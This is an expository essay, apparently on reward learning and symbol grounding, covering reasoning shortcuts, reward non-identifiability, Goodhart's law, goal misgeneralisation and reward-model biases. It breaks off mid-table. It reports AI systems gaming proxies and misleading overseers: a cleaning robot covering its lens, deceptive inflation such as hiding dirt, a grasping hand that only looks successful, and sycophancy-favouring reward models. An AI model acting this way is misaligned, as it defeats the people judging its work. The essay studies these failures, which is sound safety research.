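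Armstrong treats most of these as ordinary hypotheses. Enough observations will show whether the speaker's symbol predicts rabbits or storms better. Relations among the speaker's symbols also help. Suppose a translator suspects that "gavagai" means either *rabbit* or *cooked meal* and that another word, "snark", means *fur*. If the speaker nearly always expects snark where there is gavagai, *rabbit* becomes more likely. If she never does, *cooked meal* becomes more likely. This doesn't conflict with Newman's objection, because the translator already has a guess about how "snark" connects to the world. But this kind of evidence can't always separate meaning from belief. A speaker who has only seen white rabbits would behave the same way whether her word means *white rabbit* or it means *rabbit* and she believes all rabbits are white.

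*Undetached rabbit part* is harder to rule out, because there is one wherever there is a rabbit. Armstrong answers that if nothing in the speaker's normal life separates the two meanings, they are synonyms for her, as "cat" and "black" were for the network. A bizarre enough situation might separate them, but it would be hard to say whether her reaction showed what she had always meant or extended the word to something new.

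That answer works for presence and absence, but I think it fails for amounts, and a learner's goal usually involves amounts. Someone who wants as many rabbits as possible would be content with ten small ones, while someone who wants as many undetached rabbit parts as possible would also care whether any of them had lost an ear. Language offers a solution, as Armstrong notes, because it lets people describe distinctions they have never met in practice. A translator who has learned enough of the language can ask the speaker about the ear, but a robot that only collects choices between photographs cannot.

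## Can preference data alone settle what a learner's concepts refer to?

Preference data alone generally can't settle what a learner's concepts refer to. People judge how good or bad a situation is, and they can judge different situations the same way. A learner can then confuse those situations and still predict every judgment correctly, however much data it collects. The cleaning robot that mistook clutter for dirt had a simpler problem, because its training photographs never showed one without the other. But a learner can confuse its concepts even when the photographs include every combination.

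### Pedestrians and red lights

The clearest examples come from neuro-symbolic AI, in which a neural network extracts concepts from raw input and a logical rule draws conclusions from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews *reasoning shortcuts*, cases in which such a system follows a correct rule and reaches correct conclusions but has attached its concepts to the wrong things.

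The main example is a self-driving car whose engineers write the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. The training data consist of dashcam images, each labeled with the correct action but not with what the image shows. Training adjusts how the network sets two variables, which the engineers have named "pedestrian" and "red light", until the rule gives the correct actions. But a network that turns on "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights also gets every action right, because the rule treats the two alike. The mix-up matters when somebody reuses the variables with a different rule. An ambulance that uses the same network and may cross red lights in an emergency would drive on when there are people in the road, because the network registers them as a red light.

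A preference learner gets photographs and people's judgments of them. The concepts that connect the two are latent variables, which nobody observes directly.

According to Marconato and colleagues, shortcuts can arise even with unlimited, error-free data if two conditions hold. The rule must give the same label to more than one combination of concepts, and the network must be flexible enough to learn a wrong mapping. To count the shortcuts, they assume that an image determines which concepts are present and that the concepts determine the label. Write g for the true combination of concepts in an image, α(g) for the combination that the network reports, and β for the rule. The network fits the data perfectly if

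β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g in the training data. The correct mapping, α(g) = g, always passes this test, and any other mapping that passes is a shortcut.

If M combinations of concepts share a label, the network can map each one to any of the M and still get the label right, which multiplies the number of passing mappings by M to the power M. Suppose the driving task has a third concept, a green light, and the car may go only if the light is green and there is no red light or pedestrian. One of the eight combinations then means "go", and the other seven mean "stop". If the data include all eight, 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings give the right action every time, but only one of them identifies the concepts correctly in every case.

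### Counting the cleaning robot's options

Suppose the cleaning robot has two yes-or-no concepts, "dirty floor" and "broken object". There are four kinds of room, and the robot's variables can describe each kind in four ways, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. The number that fit people's judgments depends on how much information those judgments contain.

| Room | People object if anything is wrong | Each fault counts 1 | Dirt counts 2, breakage counts 1 |
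|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | no | 0 | 0 |
| Broken object only | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty floor only | yes | 1 | 2 |
| Both | yes | 2 | 3 |
| **Mappings that fit** | **27** | **4** | **1** |

If people only say whether they object, the robot has to describe the faultless room correctly, because "nothing dirty, nothing broken" is the only description that predicts no objection. For each of the other three rooms, any of the three faulty descriptions predicts an objection, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings fit the answers. One swaps dirt and breakage. Another describes every faulty room as having a dirty floor and nothing broken, so the variable for broken objects never turns on.

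If each fault counts 1 and people report the total, the robot has to describe the faultless room and the room with two faults correctly, since no other description gives 0 or 2. The two rooms with one fault have the same score, so the robot can describe each in either of two ways, which gives 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 mappings.

If dirt counts 2 and breakage counts 1, each score matches only one combination of dirt and breakage, so only the correct mapping remains. Marconato and colleagues draw the same contrast between an "or" rule and the rule 2C₁ + C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the two concepts.

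To narrow the possibilities to one mapping, the robot has to know the weights, observe exact scores and see all four kinds of room. If every training room were either faultless or both dirty and broken, the data would not constrain how the robot describes rooms with a single fault. It could describe each of those two kinds in any of four ways, so the number of possible mappings would rise from 1 to 16. The robot that confused dirt with clutter had the same gap in its training data.

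Marconato and colleagues also report that if there are no shortcuts, any system that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts, as long as it can't fit equally well by hedging between combinations with different labels. This guarantee covers only images of the kind that occur in training. If every dirty floor in the photographs is also dark, a detector of darkness passes as a detector of dirt. So even with no shortcuts, a system can learn a proxy, a feature that accompanies the intended one in training but may not later.

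### When the robot has to learn the weights too

The car's engineers give it the rule, but a preference learner has to work out how much people care about each thing. Suppose the true weights are 2 for dirt and 1 for breakage, and the robot knows only that people's scores have the form w₁C₁ + w₂C₂. It has to learn both the weights and what C₁ and C₂ stand for.

If the robot swaps the concepts, so that C₁ stands for breakage and C₂ for dirt, and swaps the weights to match, every score stays the same.

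It can also negate a concept. Suppose C₁ has a weight of −2 and is 1 when the floor is *clean*. A clean floor now contributes −2 instead of 0, and a dirty floor contributes 0 instead of 2, so every room's score falls by 2. A robot that observed exact scores would detect the change, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that comparisons can't reveal a constant shift.

The robot can do both at once. If C₁ is 1 when nothing is broken and has a weight of −1, and C₂ is 1 when the floor is dirty and has a weight of 2, the four rooms in the table score −1, 0, 1 and 2. The true scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the differences between rooms are the same.

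With weights of 2 and 1, there are exactly 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 solutions, because the concepts can be assigned to the two variables in two ways and each variable can be oriented in two ways. Equal weights would allow more. If the robot observed exact scores and its formula had no constant term, it could still swap the concepts but not negate them, leaving two solutions.

All eight solutions rank the rooms in the same order and by the same margins, so a robot that only maximises its learned reward will behave the same way under any of them. As with the ambulance, problems arise when someone reuses a variable, for example by telling the robot to call a repairer whenever "broken object" is on.

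Comparisons can leave more than one constant in the scores undetermined. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strong preferences are, notes that a model can meaningfully compare only items that similar training comparisons connect. Suppose raters compare kitchens with kitchens and bathrooms with bathrooms, but never one with the other. Adding 100 to every bathroom's score changes none of the predicted answers to these comparisons, so the data can't show whether a filthy bathroom is worse than a slightly dusty kitchen. A neural network still produces scores for both, but the gap between them depends on how the network generalises.

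### Preferences or mistakes?

The counts above assume that people's judgments follow reliably from what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour, so the person's policy is π = p(R). The planner includes all of the person's biases, forgetfulness and poor planning.

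They then suppose that the learner knows the policy π perfectly. Even then, it can't work out the reward function R, because for any reward function there is a planner that produces π. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always output π.

Suppose a housekeeper mops every evening and never dusts. She might want a spotless house and keep forgetting to dust, or she might not mind dust. People would consider those explanations, but her behaviour also fits some absurd ones. She might want nothing and go through these motions anyway. Her reward function might give 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, which would make her perfectly rational. It might instead give −1 to whatever she does, which would mean she always picks the worst action available. And for any explanation (p, R), where p is how she plans and R is her reward function, the opposite explanation (−p,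 −R) fits equally well because the minus signs cancel, so she might also want a filthy house and be consistently wrong about how to get one.

Preferring simple explanations would not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. Given any explanation, a short program can compute the policy by applying p to R, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be, because they add little to the policy. "Reward whatever the policy does" adds only a few lines. The opposite explanation is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs.

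They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than these. It would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include the reason the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person, so an explanation contains choices that the policy doesn't determine.

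If this conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity will push the learner towards an absurd explanation. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture, because simplicity can't separate an explanation from its opposite even if the conjecture is wrong. The argument does depend on the choice of language, as Armstrong's penalty on complicated definitions does. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew which explanation was correct.

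*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) illustrates the problem with less exotic alternatives. It simulates a system that recommends videos, each with five features that viewers may enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five tricks that may keep them watching, such as cliffhangers. The probability that a viewer watches to the end is exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), where Δ_R is the distance between the video's features and her preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on her. The formula treats the two distances identically, so viewing records alone can't distinguish the features she enjoys from the tricks that keep her watching. A learner that treated watching as liking would choose videos she is likely to finish. In the simulation, she finishes about 77 per cent of these, against about 46 per cent of the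 videos she would like best.

Gorman and Armstrong express the gap in terms of entropy. The reward function and planner together contain more information than the policy:

H(R, p) > H(π).

For example, suppose an observer knows the housekeeper's policy exactly and considers (p, R) and (−p, −R) equally likely. The observer still lacks one bit of information, and watching her for longer won't provide it.

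This ambiguity is separate from the one about concepts. A robot with a perfect dirt detector still can't tell from behaviour alone whether the housekeeper wants dirt. And even if she is perfectly rational, the robot is still left with its 27 mappings if she only says whether she objects to a room. Negating a concept along with its weight changes the reward function only by a constant, so the robot's behaviour stays the same. But accepting the opposite explanation of the housekeeper reverses the reward function, and a robot that maximises it will make the house as dirty as possible.

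### Differences that change behaviour

Some ambiguity in the data is harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general test for it. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what someone wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

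*Potential shaping* is an example of a harmless difference. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts each later step. If Φ is 0 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen, and γ is 0.9, entering the kitchen from the hall earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. Returning to the hall on the next step subtracts 10 from the reward, which the discount reduces to 9, so the round trip adds nothing overall. The best policy doesn't change, although someone who read the new reward function might think the robot preferred the kitchen.

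Other differences are harmless only until the environment changes. Suppose that mopping in the training house leaves the floor dry 80 per cent of the time and wet 20 per cent. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1 per mopping. So does a reward of 0 for a dry floor and 5 for a wet one, and demonstrations of mopping can't distinguish them. In a damp house where the floor stays wet 80 per cent of the time, the first reward function still averages 1, but the second averages 4. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the chances of the outcomes change, reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well can average any value. The result requires that rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

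Comparisons of short clips do better here, because a rater can see one clip end with a dry floor and another with a wet one. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of every possible clip determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment, if raters make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Unlike comparisons of photographs, these also determine the constant, because the clips differ in length and adding a constant to every step changes a longer clip's total by more. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a practical version of this remedy, in which researchers added 50 pairs of clips with computer-generated answers to compensate for such ambiguities.

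The raters' mistakes are useful because how often they make them indicates how far apart two clips are in value. If raters choose one clip over another 95 per cent of the time, the gap is larger than if they choose it 73 per cent of the time. Raters who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the clips, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that knows only that someone prefers a clean floor to a dusty one, and a dusty one to a flooded one, can't work out how much risk of a flood to accept to get rid of the dust.

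But this information is only as reliable as the assumption about how people make mistakes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* compares the assumption that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards with the assumption that they judge it by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. A robot idling in a clean room would do well on summed reward, while a robot scrubbing efficiently in a filthy room would do well on regret. The same answers can therefore lead to different reward functions under the two assumptions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) warns that a recovered reward function may differ from the intended one and fail in later use, and it proposes making the learner robust to the remaining ambiguity.

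Skalse and colleagues also take the set of states as given and assume that the learner can observe them. In their framework, identifying a reward function means finding out how much people value, say, state 17. It doesn't determine whether state 17 is a room with a dirty floor or one with a broken lamp. Even their most favourable result therefore assumes that someone has already grounded the states.

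### What breaks the tie

Varying the situations can reduce the ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a network trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sums. If the training data are a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 2 and a 3 with the label 5, the network can misread all four digits and still get both sums right. Adding a pair of fives with the label 10 fixes the meaning of "5", which then fixes "4". Adding a 3 and a 5 with the label 8 fixes "3", which then fixes "2". For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues find that combining two kinds of data helps when each removes ambiguity that the other leaves. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most kinds seem to share similar ambiguities within one environment.

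New questions about the same situations can help too. Suppose people say whether they object to a room and also whether they would call a repairer, which they would do exactly when something is broken. The faultless room and the room that is only dirty now each get a unique pair of answers, but the two rooms with a broken object still get the same pair. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 of the 27 mappings.

Engineers can also restrict what the network can learn. If the robot has to reconstruct each situation from its concepts, it can't describe two kinds of room in the same way. It still has to describe the faultless room correctly, but it can assign the other three descriptions to the other three kinds of room in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. Using separate networks for the floor and the objects leaves only the correct mapping. Both networks have to stay off in the faultless room, or the robot would predict an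 objection there. Each must then turn on for its own fault, or the robot couldn't predict an objection to a room with only that fault. However, this requires separating the floor from the objects in each photograph, and Marconato and colleagues warn that isolating the relevant parts of an image can be hard in realistic scenes.

The most direct way to supply the missing information is to label the concepts. Where people only say whether they object, labelling each kind of faulty room divides the number of possible mappings by three, from 27 to 9, then 3, then 1. Where the weights are unknown, labelling just two rooms, one faultless and one only dirty, is enough to identify the correct solution among the eight, because every other way of swapping or negating the concepts changes at least one of the two descriptions. But a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still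 get the others wrong, and the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no concept. In the tests that Marconato and colleagues survey, concept labels removed all shortcuts from arithmetic and simple visual-reasoning tasks, but not from the driving task.

Engineers can find out which concepts need labels by training several networks on the same data. If the networks all predict people's judgments well but disagree about which rooms contain broken objects, the judgments haven't settled what "broken" refers to. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have, since the networks might all have learned the same shortcut.

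Assumptions about the person can also break a tie. If the robot assumes that people dislike both dirt and breakage, both weights must be positive, which rules out negation and reduces the eight solutions to two. If it also assumes that people mind dirt more, only the correct one remains. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead tries to make the learner's assumptions true by influencing raters, for instance through training, to judge clips as its model expects.

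A learner that has only behaviour to go on needs some assumption of this kind to tell preferences from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions state what counts as roughly rational or which reward functions are likely. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Gorman and Armstrong compare the assumptions to labelled data points. One of their examples is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. They think writing out a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

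No amount of observed behaviour can confirm an assumption about what counts as a mistake, whereas anyone can check the label "dirty floor" by looking at the floor. Such assumptions also need grounding. For example, a robot can't use an assumption about insults shouted in anger until something inside it corresponds to an insult and to anger.

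## What happens when a learner pursues wrongly grounded preferences?

A learner that pursues a wrongly grounded preference seeks out situations where its proxy is high, including those where the proxy no longer matches what people want. An error that hardly matters for predicting people's judgments can therefore determine what the learner does.

Suppose the cleaning robot computes its "cleanliness" number from its own camera image. A dirty kitchen scores 2 and a clean one scores 8. A cloth over the lens produces a dark image with no stains, which the network scores at 7. Suppose also that a cloth had slipped over the lens in 2 of every 1,000 photographs the engineers held back for testing. Even if the network gets every comparison involving those photographs wrong, it can still predict about 99.6 per cent of the answers.

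When the robot acts, it receives a penalty for the energy it uses. The penalty is 0.1 for covering the lens and between 0.5 and 3 for cleaning, depending on the dirt. In a slightly dusty kitchen, cleaning yields 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 and covering the lens yields 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, so the robot cleans. In a filthy kitchen, cleaning yields 8 − 3 = 5, so the robot covers the lens. It switches when the penalty for cleaning exceeds 1.1, so an owner who tested it in a tidy house would notice nothing wrong.

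*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example about a program that generates answers. Two ordinary answers, with true values of 0.9 and 0.6, each come up 49 per cent of the time, and a bad answer, with a true value of 0.4, comes up 2 per cent of the time. The proxy scores the ordinary answers at 0.62 and 0.48 respectively, and the bad one at 0.64. The correlation between proxy and true value across the program's usual output is about 0.88, but a program that maximises the proxy gives the bad answer every time.

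People call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody uses it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019).

### How much of a high score is real?

The simplest model treats the proxy score u as the sum of the true value v and an error x. If v and x are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected true value at a proxy score of u is

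E[v | u] = u · var(v) / (var(v) + var(x)).

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts v from u, which is their covariance divided by the variance of u. The covariance equals var(v) because the error x is independent of v. If v and x have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so a room that scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average. A formula in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) implies that the fraction also equals the square of the correlation between proxy and true value. With a correlation of 0.9, 81 per cent of the gain is real.

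This kind of error is disappointing but not dangerous, because a higher proxy score still means a better room on average. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since a learner that knows the variances can discount its scores. Discounting them all by the same fraction makes the learner's expectations realistic but doesn't change which room ranks highest.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) optimised language models against learned rewards. It points out that if independent normal noise were the only problem with a learned reward, true reward would always rise with the learned reward. In the experiments, true reward didn't always rise, so this noise can't have been the only problem.

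The error may depend on the true value. A robot that covers its lens leaves the dirt where it is, so the biggest errors occur in dirty rooms. If c is the covariance between the true value v and the error x, the fraction becomes (var(v) + c) / (var(v) + var(x) + 2c). With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, it is −0.5/2 = −0.25, and a room that scores 4 is worth −1 on average. Selecting harder for high scores then lowers the average true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that this can't happen with normal distributions if the true value varies more than the error does. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in magnitude, so var(v) + c stays positive.

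### Rare, enormous errors

Errors can also do more damage if they are usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is zero in 999 rooms out of 1,000 and 100 in the remaining one, regardless of that room's true value. Among rooms that score above 2, about 96 per cent have no error, and the average true value is about 2.3. Among rooms that score above 5, fewer than one in 3,000 is free of error, because a true value above 5 is much rarer than an error. The average true value there is close to zero, the same as for a room picked at random, so the stricter cutoff loses the benefit of the moderate one.

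Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of the selected cases falls back to the overall average as the selection threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

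Heavy-tailed errors in the reward also weaken the penalty that engineers usually apply when a language model drifts from its original behaviour during training. A model can earn a very high average reward with hardly any drift if it almost always behaves exactly as before but occasionally produces an output whose reward is enormously overestimated.

It is less clear whether real reward models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for high-scoring strings of text, but those they found were so improbable that using them 1 per cent of the time would have required a great deal of drift and raised reward by only 0.026. These results are somewhat reassuring about those two models, but the proof that light tails are safe assumes independent errors, and Kwa and colleagues think real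 errors probably aren't independent. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adds that the shape of the tail depends on the prompt, so an average over many prompts could hide a few bad ones.

The severity of the problem also depends on how answers are selected. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because the expected reward grows no faster than a power of log n.

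### The hand and the coin

A learner may behave badly because it has nothing that tracks the intended feature, because it has tied its goal to the wrong feature, or because it tracks the right feature without rewarding it. Its behaviour alone doesn't show which of these happened.

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp was rewarded for the wrong feature, how a grasp looks from one camera angle. Christiano and colleagues' method keeps collecting judgments on the agent's latest behaviour, so more answers from the same raters with the same view would have strengthened the error. OpenAI instead added visual cues that helped the raters judge depth. It described the case as an example and gave no figures on how often it occurred.

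*When Your AIs Deceive You* describes two ways a policy can go wrong by maximising how good its results look. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes people overestimate its results, as when a robot pushes dirt under the sofa. In *overjustification*, it achieves less so that people won't underestimate what it does achieve, as when a robot stops cleaning the bathroom to polish a shelf that its owner can see. The paper proves that a policy that looks best but is not must do at least one of these.

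A learner can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

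Counting how often the agent got the coin would have hidden much of this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. But the coin is often on the agent's route, and an agent that ignored it would have got it in 55.50 per cent.

Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to find out what the agent was pursuing. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. They also used 950 images, with and without a coin, to examine the part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the agent's goal was tied to a position or direction instead of the coin. The tests don't show whether some other part of the network could recognise a coin.

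In another of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Like Armstrong's network, which had seen only black cats and white dogs, the agent could not learn from its training which feature mattered.

In CoinRun, the agents failed largely because they saw too little variety in training. Goal generalisation improved greatly when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. But the original training levels had varied in almost every other respect, so someone had to know that the coin's position needed to vary too.

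Poor exploration or lack of skill is a less plausible explanation. Langosco and colleagues counted levels where the agent died or got stuck separately from levels where it reached the end without the coin. An agent that jumps over the enemies and runs past the coin has the skill to collect it.

### A spoon behind the head

In CoinRun, the learner receives the true reward during training. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when the learner has to infer the reward from comparisons. The researchers gave simulated robots three tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they generated 324 runs by mixing an expert's actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair of runs using the true reward, which gave 52,326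 comparisons without any human error. The researchers trained a neural network to infer a reward from these comparisons, and then trained a robot on that reward.

| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

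In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Movement had been slightly faster in high-reward runs, so the learned reward increased with speed, and spinning was far faster than the movement in any run in the data.

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth went with better feeding. The signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the learned reward favoured moving the spoon behind the person's head. Both rewards were tied to the wrong feature, though in the feeding task it differed from the right one, absolute distance, only in sign.

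Tien and colleagues removed a concept from the reward model by hiding the food from it. The feeding robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. It succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time, against 97.3 per cent when the reward model had all the relevant information. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from the concept missing in the reward model.

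The scratching task is more surprising. Scratching means touching the right place, moving far enough from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. The reward model had all the measurements needed to recognize scratching, but it didn't learn to combine them. When the researchers added a ready-made feature called "scratched", performance rose sharply.

These experiments can distinguish a bad reward from a failure to explore. If the robot had merely failed to find good behaviour, the learned reward should still score good behaviour higher than what the robot did. In all three tasks, it scored good behaviour lower. In feeding, for example, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored 124. The result was reversed for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With the largest data set, the good policy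 scored 816 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on that reward scored only 191. Tien and colleagues attribute HalfCheetah's poor performance to a failure to explore.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent in feeding, but only from 4 to 10 per cent in reaching and from 0 to 1.3 per cent in scratching. Neither larger networks nor a penalty for leaving the training data reliably helped, and the robot learned to exploit the penalty too. In a preliminary test on the reaching task, the problem persisted after the researchers added comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour over 50 rounds.

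The data could still be to blame, because it seems that 52,326 comparisons of only 324 runs contain much less variety than one might expect. The HalfCheetah reward did become correct with more data, but its true reward depends essentially on one feature, forward speed, which the model received directly. More comparisons seem to help most when the right feature is already easy to find.

### Reward models for language

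Language model developers train reward models on comparisons of written answers. People want accurate and useful answers, but length, formatting and a confident tone are easier to detect.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model write pairs of answers to separate these features from quality. The answers in each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair. Across four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases.

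People also liked lists, so favouring them was not in itself a mistake, and the reward models' choices differed from the majority's on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half. On average, the exaggerated features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. The imbalance is small, but a model can use it as a shortcut. These rewards were partly tied to the wrong features. Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost reduced the overall conflict from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but most of it remained.

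Newer reward models can penalise length instead of favouring it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct solutions of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. An older model favoured the padded versions. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, penalised them and more often ranked a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found lower scores for longer mathematical answers.

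Fein and colleagues' test of agreement with the user comes closest to showing a concept that is present but not rewarded. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. When they then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of the original right answers may have been lucky guesses, especially for the weakest model, but that is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The researchers could not remove the effect by deleting a single direction from the model's internal representation without also losing useful agreement with users who were right.

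*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model whose misplaced reward for sycophancy is visible in its weights. The model scores answers on named features and learned its weights from choices that another language model made while following a written constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Because the feature had a name and a weight, the researchers could add a penalty, which made ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

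Penalising one wrong feature can push the learner towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as they intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither changed when the model trained without the penalty. One plausible reason is that hedging makes answers longer and reward models tend to score it lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent.

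Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. This is because training changes which answers the model produces. The cleaning robot passed its test for the same reason. They recommend testing on what the model produces after training and measuring several other features at the same time, though the bias could still have moved to a feature nobody measured. For the cleaning robot, this means visiting houses where it has worked and checking the lens as well as the floor.

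## What do our preferences refer to in a world model unlike ours?

Our preferences refer to things as our own model of the world describes them, and a learner with a different model may contain nothing that matches. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants her house free of dirt. If the robot models the house as residues, fibres and bacterial counts, somebody has to specify which combinations of those count as the dirt she minds. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, named this difficulty after posts by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. The variable "dirt" in the owner's model feels to her like a pointer to something real, and the problem is to work out what it points to, if anything.

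The argument starts from the premise that people value actual states of the world, not their own estimates of them. Someone who pays to have her name etched on a plaque and launched out of the solar system wants the name to be there, even though she would never find out if a technician left it off.

People can't observe the state of the whole world, and more data doesn't always help, because things that look the same can differ inside, as when an apparent smile is really a grimace. People also don't care about the world in its finest detail. They valued trees and one another long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Their preferences must therefore depend on latent variables in their world models, such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear.

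The last premise is that another model needn't contain the variables a person's preferences refer to. The learner may divide the world differently, and some of the person's variables may match nothing. If she wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what satisfying her preference would mean.

### A genocide that the pictures leave out

In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One of these worlds has a genocide in an obscure country that the pictures don't show. She would rank that world low if she knew about it.

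O stands for the pictures, Λ for the latent variables in her model and u(Λ) for her utility. Her ranking can only reflect E[u(Λ) | O], her expected utility given the pictures. Suppose a genocide has a utility of −1,000 and its absence 0, and she puts the chance of a genocide at 1 per cent when the pictures look ordinary and 95 per cent when they include a news report of mass graves.

| World | What the pictures show | Her estimate | Actual utility |
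|---|---|---|---|
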